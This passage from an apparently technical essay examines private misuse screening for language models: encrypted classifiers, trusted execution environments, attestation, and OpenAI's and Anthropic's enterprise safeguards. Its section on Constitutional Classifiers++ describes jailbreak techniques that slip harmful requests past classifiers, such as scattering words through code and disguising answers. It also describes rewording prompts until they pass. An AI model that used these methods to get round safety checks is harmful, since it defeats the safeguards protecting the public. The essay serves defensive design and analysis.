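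This result guarantees that a private classifier is possible, but it may be slow, and encryption won't correct its mistakes.

### A classifier with three weights

A simple classifier adds up weighted features of the text and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a provider wants to catch people writing gift-card scams. Its classifier counts three terms and flags any prompt whose weighted total is above 5.

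| Term | Weight | Count in a request to write a scam | Count in a question about a suspicious message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gift card" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "urgent" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "scam" | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 8 | 4 |

The negative weight lets the question through, because people who write scams seldom use the word. The two sides can calculate the first score privately:

1. The user encrypts the counts 2, 1 and 0 and sends them to the provider.
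2. The provider multiplies each encrypted count by its weight and adds the results. This gives an encrypted 8, which the provider can't read.
3. The provider adds a random number, say 20, and sends back the encrypted total. The user decrypts it and gets 28.
4. The prompt is over the threshold if the user's number is greater than 20 + 5 = 25. The two sides run a separate protocol that compares 28 with 25 and reveals only which is larger.

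The last step is a version of the problem Andrew Yao used to introduce this field in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The random number in step 3 keeps users from learning the classifier's weights. Without it, a user could submit the counts 1, 0 and 0, get back 3, and so learn the first weight. Two more queries would reveal the other weights.

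A user can still cheat by entering 0 instead of 28 in the comparison. Protocols that prevent this exist, but they take more computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models privately. Only four protect against participants who break the protocol, while 55 assume that everyone follows it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that wants to protect its own records, but misuse screening has to work against users who try to get around it.

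Real classifiers use hundreds or thousands of features, such as the numbers in an embedding, and a weighted sum of that length is still quick to compute under encryption. Encryption doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (Kaur, Cachet and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for false health claims that combines embeddings with word frequencies. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, whether or not its input was encrypted.

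Producing the embedding is the hard part, because it takes a language model. If the user's device computes the embedding, the user can submit one for a harmless prompt and send the AI model a different prompt. If the provider computes it, the provider has to run a language model on encrypted text.

### Who sees the verdict

As with a list lookup, the designer must either let the provider learn about wrongly flagged prompts or let the user keep rewording a prompt until it passes. Showing the user the exact score instead of a yes or no would make it easier to find a wording that passes, because the user could see whether each change helped.

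*HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a way to act on the verdict without showing it to the provider. The server runs both the classifier and the main model under homomorphic encryption, and the user receives either the model's answer or a refusal. One way to do this is to have the classifier produce an encrypted flag b, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The server then calculates

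b × refusal + (1 − b) × answer

and sends the result to the user, who decrypts one text or the other.

Many encrypted models use approximate arithmetic, so a score close to the threshold might produce a flag of 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. The formula would then mix the two texts, and the user might receive nonsense. The designer can push the flag closer to 0 or 1 with further calculations, but these add to the running time.

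### Why language models are slow under encryption

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through dozens of similar layers. Each layer multiplies large tables of numbers and then applies a few functions that are not simple sums or products. On ordinary computers the multiplications take most of the time. Das and colleagues explain that the other functions become the main burden under encryption.

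One of these functions is softmax, which turns a set of scores into proportions that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The homomorphic encryption these systems use supports only addition and multiplication, so the server has to replace eˣ with a polynomial such as 1 + x + x²/2. For x = 1 this gives 2.5, fairly close to the true value of 2.72. For x = 4 it gives 13, but the true value is about 55. Staying accurate over a wider range of values takes a polynomial with higher powers of x, and so more multiplications.

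A few unusually large numbers inside the model can therefore slow the whole calculation. To narrow the range, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, use an existing technique that spreads large values over many positions. They also made some functions less exact where the model could tolerate it, which for one function cut the total degree of the polynomials over all 32 layers from 2,048 to 736.

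The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79. The test used about 1,000 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption, so it leaves out any errors that encryption adds.

Multiplication depth is another obstacle, because each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation. The settings that Fan and colleagues chose allow at most 37 multiplications in a row, but the polynomials alone need 1,290 over the 32 layers. The server therefore has to refresh the ciphertexts repeatedly, a slow operation called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping took 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds spent on a typical layer.

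Secure multiparty computation avoids bootstrapping by splitting every number between two or more computers. One computer might hold 3 and another 5 to represent 8, and neither can work out the number from its own share alone. The computers can add numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or evaluate functions such as softmax. BumbleBee, a system reviewed by Das and colleagues, combines this method with homomorphic encryption. It exchanged 5.6 gigabytes and took almost 14 minutes for each token it generated.

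Das and colleagues also estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. Systems that exchange data would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, however fast the computers were. As of July 2026, the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, the same as in 2024.

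### The fastest encrypted models

A classifier has an advantage over a chatbot because it can read the whole prompt in one pass and produce a single score, while a chatbot needs another pass for every token of its answer. It isn't always clear whether a published speed is for reading a prompt or writing an answer. *OpenPcc*, for example, reports that THOR, a system based on homomorphic encryption, generates only about 0.2 tokens per second. But THOR's main test used BERT-base, a small model that is suited to classifying text and doesn't write answers. It took 10.4 minutes to process 128 tokens, or about 0.2 tokens per second, so the figure in *OpenPcc* is probably a reading speed.

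The table compares four other systems. *MOAI*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, speeds up the same kind of model that THOR ran. SIGMA ran models with up to 13 billion parameters in 2024.

| System | Model size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOAI* | 0.11 billion parameters | One GPU | 2.4 minutes per input, averaged over a batch |
| Fan and colleagues | 8 billion | One Nvidia H100 | 6.1 minutes for 128 tokens |
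| Belfort's Bel-0 | 8 billion | Eight Nvidia B200s | Under 5 seconds before the answer starts, then 1.7 tokens per second |
| SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion | GPUs at two parties, plus a trusted dealer | 23 to 38 seconds per pass, not counting preparation |

These systems differ in what they protect and which steps their reported times include. SIGMA's preparation, for instance, involves delivering 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys for every query. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems could be compared directly.

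The average time per input in a batch can also be misleading. A consumer graphics card can now run a model the size of BERT-base on 256 inputs together at an average of about 7 seconds each, but the whole batch takes half an hour. The inputs would normally have to come from the same user, because a server can't ordinarily combine ciphertexts made with different users' keys. Batching might suit a company with thousands of documents to classify overnight, but it doesn't help someone waiting for a chatbot to answer.

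Bel-0, which the Belgian company Belfort released on November 30, 2026, comes closest to a usable speed. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted text. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) describes it as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. *Belfort AI* (4Nieuws, 2026) calls it 70 times slower than running a model the usual way and cites a WIRED estimate that it costs 600 times as much.

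The public version does not yet keep prompts private from Belfort. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users share one secret key, and the company has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can therefore decrypt it, and Belfort tells people to use only test data. The shared key is a shortcut for the demonstration, since testers have also run the system with their own keys. But with separate keys, each user would have to upload about 45 gigabytes of additional keys that the server needs for its calculations, or 4.5 billion gigabytes for 100 million users.

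Even with separate keys, the server would know when a user sent a prompt, how large it was and which network address it came from. Belfort also provides no proof that the server ran the right model, so a user could not tell whether the provider had swapped the agreed misuse classifier for one that detected something else.

Bel-0's speed gives a rough idea of what large-scale screening would require. Before it can start answering, it has to process a prompt of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If a classifier of the same size took the full five seconds on eight GPUs, screening a billion short prompts a day would keep about 460,000 GPUs busy. The exact-match lookup with an OPRF needed two processor cores. A smaller classifier would reduce the difference, as would serving several users on the same hardware, which Belfort plans to do in 2027. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*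 (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) called existing systems "far from practical deployment" earlier in the year. Bel-0 makes that too pessimistic for sorting a small number of sensitive documents, but it still holds for screening all of a large provider's traffic.

### How deployed classifiers work

Providers already run classifiers on readable prompts at this scale. Anthropic's are among the best documented, and they screen mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a description of harmful and acceptable kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. It trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check the model's answer as it was written.

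The first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers get around misuse classifiers. Some scatter the words of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to put them back together. Others tell the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checks only the disguised answer may not flag it.

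These disguises can make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 32% and 49% with two of them. Cunningham and colleagues still considered them a serious threat, because other disguises might reduce the model's capability less.

They solved this by checking the answer together with the prompt. In tests by people paid to break the system, this change halved the number of serious weaknesses found per attempt, but it also made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run. They recovered the cost by checking most traffic with a linear probe, which is much cheaper.

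A probe takes a weighted sum of activations, the numbers the main model calculates as it processes text. The gift-card classifier did the same with word counts. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

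In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

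### Savings that encryption takes away

A probe takes little extra compute because it reuses the main model's computation. If the main model runs on readable text, the provider already has the prompt, so encrypting the probe would not hide it. If the main model runs under encryption, the probe adds little more than an encrypted weighted sum, but the provider must first run the main model under encryption, and commercial models are far larger than Bel-0. A separate encrypted classifier could be smaller, but it would protect the user only if the main model also ran out of the provider's view, for example on the user's own device.

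Encryption also makes it harder to send only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, because the server can't read the probe's score and so doesn't know which 5.5% to send. It could run the larger classifier on every conversation, which would take about 18 times as many checks. Or the protocol could reveal which conversations the probe found suspicious, but the provider would then learn something about one conversation in 18, almost all of them harmless.

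Checking answers is also harder. An encrypted classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it has to process every new token, and the server can't stop early when the score gets too high because it can't read the score.

Designers therefore have a reason to choose small classifiers. But cryptographers have proved, under widely accepted assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt.

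### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless prompts when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives a billion prompts a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. If the classifier catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful prompts, it flags 9,000. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts, that adds about a million false positives, so fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts are harmful.

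The next table repeats this calculation with Anthropic's published rates. The figure of 9,000 harmful prompts caught a day is still an assumption, because nobody has published a catch rate for real traffic.

| False positives or flags | Flags per day | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of harmless prompts (example) | 1.01 million | 1 million | 0.9% |
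| 0.38% of harmless prompts (2025 version) | 3.81 million | 3.8 million | 0.24% |
| 0.05% of all prompts (2026 version) | 500,000 | 491,000 | 1.8% |

The 0.38% may overstate the older design's false positive rate, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their own implementation of it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The newer system's 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so even if the system caught every case of misuse, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

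These shares depend heavily on how common misuse is. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, 18% of the newer system's flags would be right. If it were one in a million, which may be closer to the truth for weapons of mass destruction, fewer than 0.2% would be. For half the flags to be right at the original rate of one harmful prompt in 100,000, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 111,000, about 1/55 of the newer system's rate in the table.

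If the classifier reports to the provider, the promise that the provider learns nothing covers only the prompts that the classifier doesn't flag. At the 2026 false-positive rate, someone who sends ten harmless prompts a day could expect about two to be flagged each year.

Some users would get more of those flags than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, so a biology student might be flagged every week and a novelist never. A threshold like the one in Apple's design would do little to protect the student, because the student's false flags all have the same cause. A provider would probably also want separate classifiers for fraud, cyberattacks and other kinds of misuse, each with its own false positives.

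A provider that can read prompts can give the flagged ones a slower, more careful check. If the prompts are hidden, the provider has to either decrypt half a million harmless prompts a day for this second check or run an even larger model under encryption. The design in *HE-Guardrail* doesn't expose anyone's prompts, because the provider never learns that a prompt was flagged. However, harmless prompts flagged by mistake are refused, and users can't get a refusal reviewed without showing someone the prompt.

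### Misuse spread over several requests

Hiding flags from the provider also helps attackers who try many times. Suppose a classifier catches each version of a harmful prompt with 90% probability, independently of the others. After 22 tries, there is a 90% chance that at least one version has gotten through. The classifier will also have flagged the same account about 20 times by then, which would let the provider notice the attack and close the account, but a provider that can't count flags may never notice it.

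The server could instead keep an encrypted count for each account. Adding an encrypted 0 or 1 after each prompt takes almost no computation. The server and the user's software could then run a private comparison, like the one in the gift-card example, from which the provider learns only whether the count has passed a limit. The user's software would have to take part because the user has the key, but the provider could withhold further answers until the software did so.

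The same method can add up scores that are too low to trigger a flag on their own. With a threshold of 5, prompts that score 2, 1 and 3 would trigger a flag only when added together, for a total of 6. Over enough time, however, an honest user's total would also exceed any fixed limit, so the system would have to let old scores expire or compare the total with the number of prompts.

A total also doesn't reflect how requests fit together. A question about a weakness in a company's software and a later one about avoiding the company's security tools may both score close to zero. To connect them, the classifier has to process both texts together, which requires keeping the encrypted history and running the model over all of it. Bel-0 can't yet do this even for a single conversation, because it keeps no history. It also limits a prompt and its answer to 513 tokens combined, while a business account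 may send millions of tokens a day.

An attacker who uses several accounts is harder to detect, because each account would normally have its own encryption key. If two or more servers hold shares of everyone's prompts, as in secure multiparty computation, they can look for patterns across accounts without any of them reading the prompts. But users then have to trust the servers not to combine the shares, and the servers have to exchange gigabytes of data for each pass through even a medium-sized model.

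## Screening inside hardware the provider cannot look into

Encrypted classifiers are slow partly because the server can't read its own results. Software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, avoids this problem because it decrypts the prompt and works on ordinary text. It can read a lightweight probe's score, send only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, and stop a harmful answer partway through.

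It also runs at close to normal speed. On an Nvidia H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model, *OpenPcc* adds a single-digit percentage to the chip's time per request, on top of the overhead of the hardware protection itself. Bel-0, which runs a model of the same size under encryption, is about 70 times slower than normal.

In exchange, the user has to trust a chip maker and a large amount of software.

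### Checking a computer from a distance

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a provider can move existing software into one with few changes.

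Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* points out that protecting the main processor is not enough, because language models also need graphics chips. The H100 graphics chip therefore has its own protected mode, and it and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange.

Isolation is useful only if the user knows which program is inside. As the protected machine starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it, and the hardware combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the pieces of software, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the measurement after n pieces is

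mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(cₙ))

A program that loads late can't remove earlier programs from the measurement, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. Changing even one letter of the code gives an unrelated measurement, so a screening program with an extra line that copies prompts to a disk would have a different measurement from the approved version.

The user's software checks the measurement before it sends anything:

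1. It sends the TEE a random number.
2. The program in the TEE creates a public key for encrypting prompts and a private key for decrypting them. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key.
4. The user's software confirms that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement belongs to an approved version.
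5. If all of this is correct, it encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Including the public key in the report prevents the operator from substituting a different key and reading the prompt.

The same check can protect the provider's model when it runs on someone else's machines. In Red Hat's design, the provider releases the decryption key for the model's weights only after attestation succeeds, and only the software inside the TEE can decrypt the weights.

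Users can't tell from a measurement alone what the program does. The provider can therefore publish the source code with exact build instructions, so that anyone can build the program and get the same measurement. It can also enter each approved version in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. If the log is a Merkle tree, like the one used earlier to prove that an item is not on a list, the user's software needs only about 20 hashes to check that a measurement is in a log of a million.

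If everyone sees the same log, a provider can't give one customer a special version of the program without leaving a permanent record of it. But the log doesn't stop the provider from approving a program that leaks prompts.

### An alert of five bits

A program in a TEE could hold the model, the classifiers and an ordinary blocklist, and send the provider nothing but alerts.

Suppose an alert can name one of eight categories of misuse and one of four levels of severity. With "nothing to report", that makes 33 possible messages, so each carries at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits. A 2,000-character prompt is 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character. A dishonest program would need about 3,200 alerts to send all of it, so a limit on the number of alerts could prevent this.

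However, even a single bit can reveal sensitive information. An alert for prompts about joining a union, for example, would tell an employer that a worker had asked about it. Users therefore need to know what the classifier detects. Attestation can prove that the same classifier checks everyone's prompts, but a hash of its several billion weights doesn't show which prompts it flags. Publishing the weights would let attackers practise evading the classifier. An independent auditor could instead test the classifier in private and publish the hash of the version it tested.

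A system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Finding misuse spread over several requests therefore requires a record of earlier ones. A TEE can encrypt this record with a key that only approved code can obtain, and keep it on an ordinary disk.

Whoever controls the disk can't read the history but can delete it or replace it with an older copy. If the history includes a count of suspicious prompts, the older copy returns the count to an earlier value. The program can detect this by keeping a version number somewhere they can't change it.

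### What OpenAI and Anthropic have built

Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of large US banks worked with Anthropic on its new safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look. The companies' descriptions cover the first two questions better than the others.

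**Private Safety Processing**, which OpenAI previewed on August 19, 2026, looks for patterns across related requests. In the version with zero data retention, the customer must provide storage that it controls. In the other version, which OpenAI's current data guide calls Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the content itself and may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Private Retention is available for only three of the ways software can call OpenAI's models.

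The August preview promised that customers would control the keys to any content OpenAI stored, and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The data guide describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but does not specify who has the keys.

The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone, for example against an account that coordinates with others to probe its safeguards. Only the business customer can appeal, not the employee who wrote the prompt, so a lawyer whose question set off an alert would have to persuade the bank to take it up with OpenAI.

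Private Inference protects the prompt while the model runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on November 25 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it uses "attested confidential environments" and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release, which has no date yet. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha version without a price and presents it and Private Safety Processing as the two parts of a package for businesses.

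**Enterprise Frontier Safeguards**, from Anthropic, lets customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. The automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data. Companies have to apply, and access is not guaranteed.

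| | Private Safety Processing | Private Inference | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content is | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's under Private Retention | In isolated hardware while the model runs | Customer's cloud account, if chosen |
| Who has the keys | Customer, according to the August preview | Not specified | Customer, if chosen |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | No separate signal described | Not specified; flags go to the customer |
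| Appeals | Customer can share content with OpenAI | None described | None described |
| Exceptions | Suspected child abuse images; human review of Private Retention logs if the law requires it | None described | None described |
| Attested hardware | Not mentioned in the preview or data guide | Yes | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The last row matters because customer-held keys don't determine who can read the content. To find a pattern in encrypted conversations, the screening software has to decrypt them, so the customer has to let it use the key. If the software runs on an ordinary server, an employee with enough access could alter it or copy the text from memory. Company rules and access controls may make this very unlikely, but the customer can't check them from outside. With attestation, the customer's key server could release the key only to the approved program.

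OpenAI may already do some of this. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), Miller, who audits such systems, links to OpenAI's white paper on Private Safety Processing as a forerunner of OpenAI's private inference. He also links to an earlier Anthropic paper on running models in protected virtual machines. Neither link shows that the products' screening runs in attested hardware. This matters to a customer who combines OpenAI's two products, because if the model runs in a TEE and the safety review doesn't, the prompt is easier to steal from the review.

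Apple and Meta had already put attested hardware into consumer products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. Both systems send requests through another company's relay to hide the user's internet address, and use anonymous credentials to confirm a request comes from a genuine device or app.

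The credentials keep out people who would flood the service, but they don't show what anyone is asking. They also make it hard to link two requests from the same person, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic systems are built to link them. These limits may be acceptable for summarising a family chat, but they would be much less acceptable for a model that can carry out a cyberattack.

### Leaks around and inside the hardware

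TEEs replace trust in the cloud company with trust in the chip designers, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that their security record is not particularly strong. The essay adds that users can't yet fully verify any such service. In several demonstrations, people with physical access to a machine have defeated this kind of protection.

Miller describes security failures from November 2026 that happened without an attack on the chips. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers, then cut off three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. An intruder had entered through Phala's monitoring dashboard and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. Miller thinks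 the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

A correct attestation check should detect a machine in developer mode, because its attestation report would not match the approved setup. But the user's software, or a company acting for the user, has to run the check and refuse to send the prompt if it fails.

That check would not have caught the attack on NEAR AI, another provider. NEAR ran the popular open-source program SGLang inside its TEE. One of SGLang's administrative functions can turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR had never set the password meant to protect it. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got past NEAR's own filter and used one of the administrative functions to run malicious code. The hardware worked as intended, because attestation shows which program started, not whether it has a flaw.

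The code was public, and a small company called teemoon had been reviewing every version. In August it noted that the functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR's filter protected them, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Although a public log makes outside review possible, Miller knows of only one professional audit of this family of software, from 2025, and of no private inference provider whose bug bounty programme covers it.

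A third problem affected Venice, which resells access to such systems. The user's software encrypted the prompt for the TEE and sent a public key for the TEE to use when encrypting the answer. That key was sent outside the encrypted part of the message, so Venice's servers could change it. An insider could have substituted their own key and read the answer. The researcher who reported this, known as KTibow, also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would reveal the user's messages too. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed the flaw.

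The remedy is to put the answer key inside the encrypted message, where a reseller can't replace it. The three cases show that much of the risk lies in ordinary software around the protected memory. They don't show how often TEE services fail, because Miller's article is about failures and he calls the OpenRouter group a small sample.

### Reading the shadows

An operator who can't read a program's memory may still see which parts the program uses. This could expose a blocklist lookup, because a program that reads one row of the list directly reveals roughly which hash it is looking up.

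The program can avoid this by reading the whole list every time. A million 128-bit hashes take up 16 megabytes, so at 10 gigabytes per second a full pass takes 1.6 milliseconds. A billion prompts a day would need about 19 processor cores. That is more than the two cores needed for the blinded lookup with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), but negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model.

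Large models are harder to protect in this way because many of them use only some of their weights for each word, and the choice depends on the text. Reading all the weights every time would hide the choice but lose the speed this design is meant to provide.

Someone watching the network can also estimate a prompt's length from the size of the encrypted request, and can sometimes infer something about an answer's subject from the timing of its words as they are sent. Billing records show who used the service and when. A standard presented on the Cloud Security Alliance's website is designed to limit leaks through timing, payments and other metadata by making users anonymous. As in Apple's and Meta's systems, however, the provider can't close the account of someone it can't identify. It could refuse to renew an anonymous credential after several alerts, though the offender might obtain another.

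### When the approved program changes

Misuse classifiers need frequent updates because people keep finding new jailbreaks, and every update changes the measurement. A provider that updates its classifier weekly would ask users to accept 52 new programs a year, in addition to ordinary security fixes.

If the user's software accepts any version in the public log, a bad update can read prompts until a reviewer notices. If it waits a week for reviews, urgent repairs are delayed too, and the attacker at NEAR AI got in within three days. One compromise would be to delay updates to the code that controls what leaves the TEE, but let the provider replace classifiers immediately. A badly chosen classifier could then send only alerts, though possibly about the wrong subjects.

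In the abstract of a talk on such systems, OpenAI's Tetali listed software updates among their difficulties, along with appeals, incidents and deciding which components to trust. He still argued that the systems can support strong safeguards without giving staff routine access to content, and he invited other researchers to help set standards for them.

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether server-side TEEs are good enough for encrypted messaging apps. End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company can't read messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. The foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed Apple's photo-scanning plan.

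Their concern is well founded for messaging, where moving text to a TEE replaces a stronger protection with a weaker one. A business that now sends readable prompts to an AI company doesn't have that stronger protection, so even an imperfect TEE reduces the number of people who could read its prompts, as long as the provider doesn't use the hardware to justify keeping more prompts.

### Alerts without evidence

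Suppose OpenAI receives an alert marked "cyber, high severity" about a bank. The alert would look the same whether a thief had stolen an employee's password or the bank's security team was testing its own network. Telling these cases apart matters because, at the misuse rate assumed in the previous section, at most about 2% of even a good classifier's flags would be correct.

Both companies leave the investigation to the customer, as many of Anthropic's customers wanted. This works well when credentials are stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief and has the records that would identify them. Gogia thinks zero data retention shifts the work of gathering evidence to the customer.

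Relying on customers to act on alerts works badly if the customer is the attacker. A company set up to commit fraud would ignore its alerts and delete the conversations that triggered them. OpenAI could close the account based on the signal, at the risk of cutting off an innocent business. It could also use its right to keep and read flagged content, but only after giving written notice. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what Anthropic can do if a customer ignores a flag.

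Checking alerts inside the TEE before sending them out could make them more reliable. A larger model there could read the whole history, compare it with the customer's stated line of work, and withdraw most of the mistaken flags. This would be far too slow under encryption, but in protected hardware it adds only an ordinary amount of computation. The customer could also send the model an explanation and have it reconsider, without any person reading the conversation.

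The alert could also include a commitment to the flagged text. If the customer later appealed and shared the conversation along with the commitment's random string, the provider could confirm that the shared text caused the alert and was not a harmless replacement.

Better hardware would not satisfy people who object to the monitoring itself. One of them appears to be Moxie Marlinspike, known for the messaging app Signal, who now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. The headline of Constantin (2026) is *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*.

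### Hardware guarantees and cryptographic ones

The table compares an exact lookup with an OPRF, automated screening in a TEE, and automated screening on ordinary servers under company rules.

| | Private membership test (OPRF) | Screening in a TEE | Screening on ordinary servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user trusts | A hard mathematical problem for the list's secrecy; random blinding for the prompt | Chip makers, the approved software and whoever reviews it | The provider's staff, rules and security |
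| What it can check | Exact copies of listed items | Anything a classifier can, including patterns over time | The same |
| What leaks in normal use | The result, plus the number and timing of checks | Alerts, timing, sizes and possibly memory use | Alerts to staff; the servers handle all the text |
| Cost | About $3 a day for a billion checks | Cost of the classifiers, a few percent for the software, and the hardware's own overhead | Cost of the classifiers |
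| What outsiders can verify | The protocol and the use of one key, but not what is on the list | Which code is running, if the provider publishes it | Very little without the provider's cooperation |
| If the protection fails | Someone can test guesses against the list | Someone can read prompts | Someone can read prompts |

The OPRF has a much stronger guarantee, because it can keep a list holder from learning anything about an unlisted prompt. But it does much less, since it can't recognise a reworded request or answer the user's question.

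A TEE can protect the prompt during the check and the answer, but a single flaw may expose every conversation that passes through the machine. Frequently replacing the decryption keys can limit the damage. If the program deletes each old key, someone who steals the current one can't decrypt traffic recorded before the change.

The two methods can also work together. If a government laboratory doesn't want its list of dangerous passages in an AI company's hardware, the program in the TEE can blind the hash of each passage in a prompt and query the laboratory's server. The laboratory would learn nothing about the prompt's passages, and the AI company would receive only an alert. A flaw in the TEE could still expose the prompts, but not the list, which would stay on the laboratory's machines.

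## Who controls the list and whether a matches-only check respects privacy

If a laboratory keeps its list of dangerous passages secret, users can't see what the system is comparing their prompts with. Supporters of matches-only checks can argue that innocent users have no reason to mind:

1. A person loses privacy only when someone learns something about them.
2. The check reveals nothing about content that is not on the list.
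3. Nobody has a legitimate claim to hide content that is on the list.
4. The check therefore costs innocent people no privacy.

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a case about a drug-detection dog.

### The dog and the car

An Illinois state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning, a second officer walked a dog around the car. The dog signalled at the boot, where the officers found marijuana. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the sniff did not violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that "any interest in possessing contraband cannot be deemed 'legitimate'", so a method that reveals only contraband does not invade a legitimate privacy interest.

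Stevens contrasted the dog with a heat-sensing camera. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court had ruled that pointing such a camera at a house was a search, because it could also reveal lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

The dog ruling applies to the police, not to private companies, and it involved a car the police had already lawfully stopped. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), by contrast, the Court held that bringing a dog onto someone's front porch to sniff for drugs was a search.

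In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe systems that allow one agreed use of information and prevent others, and divide the task into five parts. Input privacy lets someone compute on data without seeing it, and output privacy keeps the result from revealing more than intended. Input verification shows that the data is genuine, and output verification shows that the computation ran correctly. Flow governance determines who can change the rules. A private membership test provides input and output privacy, but most objections to it concern verification and governance.

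### Harm without anyone learning anything

Under the first premise, privacy depends on what other people know. On this view, a machine that searched every home at night for stolen paintings and forgot everything else would do no harm to people who had none. Many of those people would still object to the intrusion, or to someone else deciding what the machine looked for.

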